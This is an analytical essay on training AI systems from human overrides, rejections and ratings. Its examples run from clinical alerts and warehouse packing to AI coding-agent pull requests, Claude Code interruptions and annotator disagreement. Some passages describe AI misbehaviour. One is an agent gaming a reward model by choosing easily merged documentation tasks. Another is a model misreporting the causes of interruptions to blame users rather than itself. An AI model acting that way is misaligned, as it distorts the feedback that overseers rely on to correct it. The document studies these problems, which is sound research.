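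Weighting is also limited in the simple vote, where a clinician with a skill of 0.9 counts at most 4.5 times as much as one with a skill of 0.2, however large β1 is. If fewer than about 18% of clinicians are skilled, the others outvote them at any value of β1.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats lack of skill as noise. Even someone with a very low β would accept a good recommendation at least half the time. The early-career nurse practitioners accept it only 20% of the time, and no positive β can produce that rate if the drug is better. Inexperience consistently pushes them towards referral. A separate term for that push, like the habit term in Xing's model, would fit better. An 80% override rate is compatible with a good drug if the push towards referral exceeds the drug's perceived advantage by about 1.4 in log-odds. Without such a term, the misleading votes still count against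 the drug, though low weights reduce their effect.

### Estimating skill from agreement

Someone has to supply a number for each clinician's skill, and Singh and colleagues estimate it from the overrides themselves. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed, and rate each clinician's skill in an area by how well the model predicts their decisions there.
2. Keep the skill ratings fixed, and retrain the reward model with more weight on the clinicians who rated highly.

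This can become circular. If the first reward model reflects what most clinicians do, it will predict the majority best and rate them as the skilled ones.

The vote above shows how this could happen. Suppose β1 is four times β0, which is enough for the skilled minority to win when the ratings are right, and each clinician's rating is the probability that the current model gives to what they did. If training begins with equal weights, the model gives overriding a probability of 70%, so overriders are rated 0.7 and accepters 0.3. Retraining with those ratings raises the probability of overriding to 80%, and further rounds raise it to 85% and then to 87.5%, where it settles.

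Starting with the true skills helps for only one round. The accepters win that round by 52% to 48%, but everyone's rating is then close to 0.5, and the majority wins the next round by 69% to 31%. Real training would be less fragile, since it would cover many decisions about heart failure, and a clinician in the minority on one drug may agree with colleagues on most others. Still, the example shows that a good starting estimate can lose its effect. Singh and colleagues plan to start from credentials and years of experience, and to revise those estimates quickly as data comes in.

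They acknowledge that the reward model could learn the clinicians' collective bias, so they check the finished model against patient outcomes in cases held back from training. If the actions it scores higher go with worse outcomes, they discard it and start again with firmer assumptions about who is skilled. They leave outcomes out of training to keep the check independent.

The check works only if the outcomes are a fair test of the decisions. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Without the drug, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones are hospitalized, and the drug cuts both risks by 26%. Clinicians give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. About 25% of the treated patients are hospitalized, compared with 16% of the untreated, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. If the company compared only these two rates, it would discard a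 correct reward model.

Inverse probability weighting, one of the methods Singh and colleagues recommend, corrects for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. A mild case on the drug counts five times, because only one in five mild cases received it, and a severe case on the drug counts 1.25 times. The hospital rates become 18.5% with the drug and 25% without it, which recovers the 26% reduction. But the calculation requires a record of how ill each patient was. If clinicians judged severity from something they saw but didn't write down, the bias would remain.

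Some outcomes never reach the company because patients change insurers or go to hospitals outside the network. Insurance claims also capture a death or an admission far better than a slow loss of function. Singh and colleagues point out that outcome-based contracts are supposed to prevent exactly this slow decline, so the check is weakest on the outcome for which these contracts most need it.

### Recommendations that disappear

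When software wrongly stops showing a recommendation, users can no longer accept or override it, so there are no new decisions to reveal the mistake or correct the score.

Singh and colleagues describe an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override suggestions to refer, the reward model scores referral lower, and the software suggests it less often. The few patients who badly need a cardiologist then get worse, and their records show a general decline that isn't linked to any override. Meanwhile the override rate is low, the reward model is consistent and the skill estimates are stable, so a company looking at them would think the system was working well.

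The authors suggest monitoring which recommendations the software has stopped making, comparing its advice with guidelines, and occasionally showing recommendations with low scores. If the software showed a dropped recommendation in 2% of eligible cases, 5,000 eligible patients would yield 100 new decisions. But the same clinicians would make those decisions, and if most of them still can't start the drug, they will override the recommendation again. Only outcomes or better estimates of skill will then reveal the mistake. Dropping the recommendation also makes it harder for clinicians to acquire the missing skill, because they lose the chance to practise.

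Giving skilled clinicians more weight also makes the reward model learn any bad habit they share faster than it would with equal weights. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias, and they warn that it could extend to unjustified differences in how clinicians treat minority patients. They want fairness constraints in place before anyone uses the framework at scale.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, provide some evidence on whether skilled people reject the right advice. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 ear images, then diagnosed them again three months later with predictions from an AI that was right on 95 of them. Without the AI, the professors were right 78.7% of the time, the senior residents 65.0% and the junior residents 54.4%. When their original diagnosis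 differed from the AI's, the professors accepted the AI's in 65.8% of cases, the senior residents in 84.0% and the junior residents in 79.7%.

The professors, the most skilled group, rejected the most advice, turning it down 26 times. At least 11 of those rejections were mistaken, because the AI was wrong on only five images and the three professors could have rejected its advice on those at most 15 times. With the AI's help the professors reached 89.7%, below the senior residents' 93.8%. The study tested reading still images against a standard set by two specialists, not prescribing, but it suggests that being good at a task and being good at judging a machine's advice can be different skills.

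Judges who overrode an algorithm did less well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring whether people improve on an algorithm when they override it, even if some outcomes are never observed. They applied these methods to bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. Training a system on those overrides as if they were expert judgment would have made it worse.

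### The reasons clinicians record

Hospitals have long recorded overrides of automatic drug alerts, and many ask clinicians to give a reason. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as a maximum dose, and do not learn from the response. The records still show what reasons people give and how often reviewers agree with them.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. That share depended heavily on the type of alert, ranging from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 95% for interactions between drugs. Reviewers counted an override as appropriate if the clinician's stated reason was acceptable and the records and guidelines supported it. Clinicians most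 often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Sometimes nearly every override is right because the alerts are so poor. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the sample was not typical. Only 28 of the alerts suited the patient. Doctors overrode 355, and the reviewers found 340 (96%) of those overrides justified. A developer could reasonably take almost any of these overrides as evidence of a bad alert.

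The hospital's log of acceptances was much less reliable. It recorded that the doctor had changed the order after the alert in 182 of the 382 cases. In at least 155 of those 182, the doctor had actually overridden the alert, typically by entering the same prescription again within 48 hours. Training on the log would therefore have rewarded alerts that doctors had worked around. The reviewers' verdicts on whether a doctor had responded appropriately were also unreliable. Their agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their differences by discussion.

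In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a primary care alert that suggested blood-pressure drugs for people with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or choose a reason for overriding it before continuing. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

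All three are reasons to wait, and some doctors came back to the advice. Doctors who saw the alerts ordered what the alerts recommended in 49.9% of cases, versus 34.6% in the comparison group, whose alerts were hidden. Counting the 742 overrides as rejections of the drug would have penalised advice that was changing practice. Acceptances again overstated agreement, since doctors who clicked to order a drug from the alert signed the order at most about a third of the time. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed an order by mistake, and one patient wrote in to ask about a drug they had never taken.

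Doctors also typed 98 comments, several of which fit the kinds that Singh and colleagues describe. "Home BP excellent" is context, since the software had only the clinic's readings. "Pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" is a judgment about how low an older patient's blood pressure should be, and "going to the ED" is workflow. "Not PCP" is harder to place. The doctor was not the patient's primary care physician, so the alert had reached the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes similar faults, including an alert for hospital admissions that goes off when an outpatient clinician opens the record. The fix is to change when the alert appears and who sees it, which is not the update target for any of the five kinds of override.

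No clinician admits to a lack of skill in the comments that Samal and colleagues print, and the menu offered no such reason. Records for the heart drug in Singh and colleagues' example are similar. In *Adherence to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Hospitalized Older People with Heart Failure* (2025), the main recorded reasons for sending patients home without an SGLT2 inhibitor were postponed treatment (29%) and a contraindication such as poor kidney function (26%). Yet *Cardio-Vasculo-Renal Benefits of SGLT2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure* (2026) cites Korean kidney and diabetes specialists who said the barriers to prescribing these drugs included limited familiarity with them and doubts about their safety for the kidneys. Some of the clinicians who write "postponed" may be in the same position as Clinician B.

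Comparing groups of clinicians can also mislead a company that is looking for a lack of skill, which clinicians may rarely admit to. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts, family and internal medicine clinicians 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Rheumatologists prescribe such drugs all the time, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain their high rate. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken one of the drugs before, but about 4% for everyone else. The rates may differ mainly because some specialties had more patients who had already done well on the drug.

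Many clinicians give no reason for overriding an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and left the reason blank for 37.7%.

Far fewer people leave comments when they are optional. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined alerts at NYU Langone Health that encouraged less intensive diabetes treatment for people aged 75 and over. A randomised trial had found that the alerts had no significant effect on prescribing, and the researchers read the comments to find out why. Clinicians commented on 764 of 66,634 alerts, about 1%. They disagreed with the guideline in 308 comments, raised workflow problems in 203, such as an alert about another clinician's responsibility,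 and reported what the patient wanted in 69.

Clinicians' comments are useful for finding out what kinds of objection exist, but they're a poor guide to how common each one is, because negative comments were more likely than positive ones and female clinicians were less likely to comment. When several alerts appeared in the same visit, the odds that a clinician acted on the diabetes alert were 31.6% lower, although the advice was the same. A system could record the number of competing alerts without questioning clinicians, and use it to judge how likely it is that a clinician who ignored an alert disagreed with it.

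### A bigger box for awkward orders

Researchers can assign instructions at random more easily in a warehouse than in a clinic, which makes it much easier to work out what caused an outcome. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, assigned instructions at random at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm there generates instructions for which items to pack in which box and in what order, and is designed to leave little empty space. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages.

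Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. Information deviations happen when workers use information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. A worker might see that a coat folds up smaller than its listed size. Complexity deviations happen when workers can't follow the instruction exactly, or prefer not to. Miller (2020) gives the examples of orders with many items or unusual shapes in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article for Olin Business School, where Zhang taught.

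Whether a worker switches to a larger or smaller box gives some indication of why they switched, since a worker who has found a tighter arrangement doesn't need a larger box. Imdahl (2023) reports in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* that roughly three quarters of the switches at Alibaba were to larger boxes, and that switching raised packing time by 50%.

The researchers trained a model to predict which orders would lead a worker to switch to a larger box. For those orders, a new version of the algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start. It was still designed to use little space for all other orders, so accommodating the workers' difficulty with awkward packages did not waste space on every order.

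The experiment ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Another abstract of the same paper, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, gives the two rates as 30.1% and 24.5%, with the same reduction in packing time.

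Some of the drop in switching was to be expected, because a worker who already has a larger box has less reason to fetch another, so packing time is the better test. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, avoiding 5.7 switches per 100 packages would save only about 2.5% of the time. The rest of the saving may have come from workers who would have managed with the small box but packed the larger one faster. Miller puts the potential savings at more than $2.6 million a year. Larger boxes may cost more in material, but the company saves more by avoiding delays.

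This seems to be what Singh and colleagues warn against, since the algorithm stopped giving correct but difficult instructions. But the two cases differ in how much the difficult option is worth. A tight box saves some cardboard, and a worker's struggle to pack it can easily cost more than that. Starting the heart drug lowers a patient's risk of going into hospital by about a quarter, so helping a clinician start it is worth some effort.

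Alibaba also didn't need to know why each worker wanted a larger box. A larger box was necessary when the listed sizes were wrong and the items didn't fit, and it saved time when the packing was fiddly. Referral to a cardiologist doesn't help in every case. It may be right for a patient whose potassium is too high, but it delays treatment for Clinician B's patient. For B, Singh and colleagues would keep the recommendation and add what he needs to act on it: the patient's kidney function and potassium, confirmation that both are within the safe range, a starting dose, and a date for the next blood test.

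## Closed pull requests and interrupted coding agents

Programmers often reject an AI's work in public, where researchers can read the discussion. Many programmers now use coding agents, AI systems that edit a project's files and run commands with little supervision. When an agent finishes a change to a project on GitHub, a site where people develop software together, it can submit a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. The project's maintainers may comment or ask for revisions, and they either merge the request, which adds the change, or close it without merging. GitHub doesn't require them to give a reason for closing it.

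In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged 71.48% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. The researchers then took 600 rejected requests from across the five agents and looked for the main reason for each rejection. They could no longer open 38, which left 562.

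### Why 562 requests failed

The last column of this table is an interpretation of Ehsani and colleagues' categories, because they did not sort the requests by the four causes of rejection.

| Reason | Requests | Share of 562 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 40.6% | Human constraint, or a model error that someone noticed at a glance |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25.3% | Missing context |
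| Failed automated checks | 99 | 17.6% | Model error |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6.0% | Model error |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4.3% | Differing values or missing context |
| Only setup or test changes | 13 | 2.3% | Often not a real rejection |
| Wrong description or branch | 9 | 1.6% | Model error or missing context |
| Agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 | 1.6% | Model error |
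| Licence or ownership problem | 4 | 0.7% | Human constraint |

The paper combines these reasons into four groups: 228 requests (38%) without meaningful review, 188 (31%) that were unsuitable as submissions, 133 (22%) with faults in the code and 13 (2%) with problems specific to agents. The percentages don't add up to 100% because they are shares of all 600 requests.

The largest row is also the hardest to interpret. A maintainer who opened a pull request, saw thousands of changed lines and moved on would leave the same record as one who never looked. The request may have been bad, or the maintainer may not have had time to review it.

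Whether a duplicate pull request counts as missing context depends on timing. If someone had already submitted the same fix, the agent could have found it in the project's public list of pull requests, and failing to look was a model error. If the other request came later, the agent could not have known about it. One maintainer closed an agent's request because a newer one combined several related changes, so the project may still have used the agent's code.

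Even a written reason can end up in a misleading category. The researchers give "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs" as an example of an unwanted feature, but the maintainer seems to have objected to the size of the request, which is closer to a human constraint. The setup and test changes included requests titled "testing DO NOT MERGE", whose creators did not want them merged.

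### Using "closed" as a label for bad code

Some companies, including Cursor, already train coding models on users' reactions. If a developer trained a reward model to predict whether a project would merge or close a pull request, and used the prediction as a measure of code quality, many of the labels on closed requests would be misleading. Only 34 of the 562 closed requests, or 6%, had code that the researchers classed as incorrect or incomplete. Adding requests closed for failed checks or ignored instructions brings the total to 142, or 25%. Even if all 228 unreviewed requests were bad too, about a third of the labels on closed requests would still be wrong or doubtful.

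Duplicate pull requests would give the reward model contradictory labels. If two agents submit nearly the same fix and the maintainer merges only one, almost identical code appears in the data as both good and bad.

Errors of that sort may cancel out, but differences between kinds of work don't. Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. A reward model that knew nothing except the type of task would score documentation above performance work by

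ln(0.84 / 0.16) − ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 1.46 points

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of that size means an 81% chance of winning a comparison. Part of the gap is probably deserved, since making a program faster is harder than describing it. But documentation is easier to check, so a busy maintainer may merge it sooner. An agent that could choose its own tasks would learn to write more documentation, whether or not the project needed it.

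In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 requests. After they adjusted for size and other factors, the odds of a merge were about half as high for requests with test code as for those without. The researchers suggest that the agents' tests may have been unconvincing. A reward model trained on these outcomes could learn to penalize test code, which few maintainers would endorse. The odds were also about ten times higher for a requester whose earlier requests had all succeeded than for one with no successes. Although a requester's record may predict good code, it is not a property of the code.

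Merges are imperfect labels too. A security scanner found new potential weaknesses in 104 of the 675 requests, and maintainers merged many of those. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 364 merged requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and found that reviewers had contributed to 56 (15.4%). In half of those cases, the agent revised its work after reviewers gave feedback. In the other half, reviewers changed the code themselves, so training on the merge would reward the agent for a person's repairs.

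Replacing maintainers' decisions with automated tests would not solve the problem. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Their reasons included broken functionality, damage to other code and poor code quality. The patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, which had no chance to revise their work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence, even when a maintainer has read the code and had time to judge it.

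### What researchers make of an unexplained closing

Peralta and colleagues tried to reduce the uncertainty by leaving out pull requests that no person had commented on. They examined 353 rejections and found clear agent failures in 35.7%, workflow causes such as duplication or inactivity in 31.2%, and no visible reason in 33.1%. Agent failures could therefore account for about 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones they caused.

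Maintainers also reject people's pull requests without explanation. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, compared 545 rejected pull requests from agents with 109 from people and found no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' and 62.4% of the people's. Many of the missing explanations therefore seem to reflect ordinary practice in software development rather than a reaction to AI.

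The study found seven categories of reason only among the agents' requests, including excessive size, distrust of AI-generated code, and an agent's lack of access to private data it needed. One project owner wrote, "I'll name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge." Such distrust is an objection to how the code was produced, and it may persist even if the code is correct.

However, the seven categories cover only about 28 of the 545 requests, and one of the categories is "not sure". Eight of the agents' requests failed because they were too large. If people's requests failed for that reason equally often, a sample of 109 of them would contain no such case about one time in five. The study shows that these reasons occur, but it is too small to establish that they are unique to agents.

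Sometimes nobody rejected the request. Devin, one of the five agents, can close its own requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections in this sample. If Devin's developer trained on those closings, the training signal would come from Devin's own timer. A few other requests were experiments, including one whose author only wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task.

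A service failure can also end a request before anyone has code to judge. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 306 rejected bug fixes. They attributed 23 to a failure of the agent, which in some cases had become unreachable or produced no code, and three to limits on how many requests a user could make. Lowering the score of the proposed fix would not restore a lost session or raise a usage limit, which require changes to the service.

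The researchers could not find a clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejections (49.3%). In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 326 closed bug fixes from the same public collection and classed only 4.0% as closed without a rationale and another 4.6% as never reviewed. They included Codex, which the other study left out, but this does not explain the difference, because the share closed without a rationale would be 5.5% without Codex.

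A more likely explanation is that the two teams differed in how they handled requests closed without a stated reason. Alam and colleagues followed links to the original bug reports and checked whether another request had fixed the same problem. They attributed 22.1% of the closings to such a fix, while Abujadallah and colleagues attributed 5.9% to a replacement or better alternative. The extra checking probably found some real causes, but it could also produce false ones, since a maintainer may have disliked a request before the competing fix appeared. A failed test also suggests a cause without proving it. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by only about 15%.

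Agreement between researchers also doesn't establish why maintainers closed the requests. Two members of Abujadallah's team initially disagreed on 93 of the 306 requests. Ehsani's team scored 0.55 out of 1 for agreement in its first round, and 0.91 after discussing and revising the categories. The higher score means that the researchers were applying the same rules, but they could still have chosen reasons the maintainers didn't have.

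Restricting the data to explained rejections would introduce a different bias. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which functional failures were the main problem in rejected requests with review comments. People may be more willing to write "this breaks the login page" than "I never got round to this", in which case the explained rejections would overstate how often the model was at fault. Among the 219 rejected security requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied, 38.8% had no stated reason, 12.3% were inactive and 10.5% introduced bugs or broke existing interfaces.

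Most of these pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. If maintainers are still as busy and duplicates still as common, faulty code should account for a smaller share of closings today.

### Why users interrupt Claude Code

Users can also stop an agent before it has finished. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and lists five common reasons.

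| Reason for interrupting | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Missing context or model error |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Model error or a technical fault |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No fault in the work |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | No fault in the work |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | New information |

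The largest category combines model error with missing context. For example, if a user interrupts to say that the project runs on an old version of Python, the interruption falls into this category whether the agent read a file that gave the version and ignored it or only the user knew the version.

The five reasons cover 68% of interruptions. The last three, which make up 19% of interruptions, don't justify lowering the score of the agent's work. Errors could explain at most the other 81%, and possibly far fewer, depending on what the mixed and unlisted groups contain.

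Claude assigned the reasons by reading each interruption and the surrounding session, then grouping similar explanations. Anthropic's staff combined and renamed some groups but could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy restrictions. A model that explains interruptions of its own work might favour "the user had not told me" over "I was wrong", and a category that combines the two would hide the bias.

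The number of interruptions also depends on how people supervise the agent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Newcomers can refuse a step before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. If Anthropic counted every interruption as a failure, Claude Code would appear to work worse for experienced users, even though they trust it more.

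### Looking for the cause in the session log

Full session logs contain much more information than a click or a closed pull request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success, so objecting to an intermediate step is evidently a normal part of getting a good result.

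Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to identify the cause of each objection in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model first extracted 29,896 apparent breakdowns between developer and agent. A second check discarded nearly half of these as unsupported, leaving 16,118. In some of the discarded cases, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. In others, it had flagged as the agent's fault something that depended on files missing from the log.

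The researchers allowed an objection to have more than one cause. They attributed 36% of objections to an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15% to a vague or incomplete instruction. For example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The researchers could not determine the cause of 27% of objections. That share was almost 50% for objections to faulty code, because the evidence was often in the project's state, which the log didn't show.

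Two experts who labelled 100 of the objections agreed on what had gone wrong 79% of the time, but on why only 65% of the time. The language model that labelled the full set matched the experts' final decision about the cause in 72% of cases. A system that used the model's labels to decide what to update would therefore start with the wrong cause more than a quarter of the time. The labels for causes did not include differing values, because Tang and colleagues judged that chat logs were not reliable evidence of a developer's preferences or values.

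People may not state a preference until they see it violated. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned the brand they wanted only after the agent had begun to act against that preference. Other users took control before the agent had done anything wrong, because it had made mistakes in earlier attempts at the same task. They were reacting to those mistakes rather than to the output they interrupted.

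One way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the objection goes away. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) did this with simulated users. Language models inferred from each of 89 recorded sessions what the user wanted and what would make them object. One agent then redid the task with instructions to avoid the actions the real user had objected to, and another had instructions to repeat them. The researchers scored each attempt on how many goals the agent met and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, so the objections did seem to concern those actions.

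This test still depends on the original log. If the language model misidentified why the user objected, the simulated user would object for the wrong reason too. In about half of the replays, the simulated users also asked for work that the real users had never requested.

Agents could avoid some of this guesswork by asking earlier. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In the SWE-chat data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although Anthropic reports a much higher rate. If the agent in the pagination example had asked whether the developer wanted separate pages or continuous scrolling, it would have had the answer before writing any code.

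## Raters who disagree about what is harmful

Companies also pay people to judge a chatbot's answers to other people's requests. Several of these raters, or annotators, often judge the same answer, so the company can see when they disagree. Suppose a user mentions a cough, the chatbot suggests tea, and one rater marks the reply as harmful while another marks it as safe. At least five things could explain the difference.

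| Explanation | The rater who said "harmful" | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing values | Thinks chatbots should leave all medical advice to doctors | See whether the disagreement survives the other checks | A personal reward model, or a rule that someone sets openly |
| Different readings | Judged the whole conversation, including what the user said | Reword the question | The instructions to raters |
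| Different factual beliefs | Thinks the tea interacts with common medicines | Give both raters the same facts | The raters' information, or the reply if the belief is true |
| Carelessness | Clicked without reading | Look at time taken and at answers to easy test items | Drop the rating |
| No settled view | Might say "safe" next week | Ask again later | Drop the rating or give it less weight |

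Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, whatever the explanation.

### Clues in the labels

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations without asking raters for their reasons. They used the public DICES dataset, in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that reproduced the rater's labels, then compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

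Some raters marked conversations unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied well. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The instructions didn't say whether that was acceptable, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to an ambiguous policy.

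They also found differences between groups, which they interpret as differences in values. For example, college-educated raters labelled the tea reply unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe. That disagreement could equally reflect different beliefs about coughs. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are also hard to separate, because anyone who clarifies the policy on changing the subject has to decide what a chatbot owes a user who is wrong.

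Another study, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), found evidence against carelessness as the cause of disagreement. It used 20,148 social media posts. Three raters had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In the test set, raters disagreed about 950 posts, 405 of them only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of the pairs who labelled these 405 posts differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words, whereas careless raters should have highlighted different ones. These pairs seem to have read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for calling it hateful, although with only three raters per post the researchers could not rule out mistakes.

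### Ratings with no view behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question on different occasions.

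One proposal sorts ratings into four categories, three of which form a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give only because the form requires one, and they should be kept out of training. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They carry a weak signal, which better questions might strengthen. Genuine preferences, at the other end, are suitable for training. The fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers ratings that result from faults in the task, such as a confusing scale. The developer should fix those faults.

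Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for classifying a rating: asking again later, rewording the question, changing the order of the items, and comparing the rater's answers across related items. None of these detects a rater who consistently reads the question in an unusual way. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both pass every check.

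The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored twice. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those the exchanges were identical. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

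These shares cover only scores that changed a lot, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no view. The category also depended partly on the content of the exchange. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because there seemed to be nothing in a greeting to have a preference about.

In PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. For their second check, Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That person may have been reacting to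 the wording, or may not have known much about reactors. Three pairs are a small sample, and one researcher judged which requests were equivalent.

### Who disappears when inconsistent raters do

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix suggests smaller effects. They split the raters at the median for consistency and simulated panels of five, whose majority decided whether a request was harmful. Using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by half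 that gap, or about 6.6 points.

Labels also flip more easily in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, aiming to draw 64% from the middle of their harm scale.

A larger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so the researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random requests scored by the same rater

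Suppose one rater gives five requests about self-harm scores of 90, 90, 95, 85 and 90. Another gives 5, 10 and 20 to three requests from people who want to avoid risks, and 90 and 95 to two requests for methods. If both raters' scores for random requests have a variance of 1,000, the first has an inconsistency of 0.01 and the second about 1.6. But the second rater has a clear view and might give the same scores next week. Raters get a higher inconsistency score under this measure when they distinguish between requests on the same theme.

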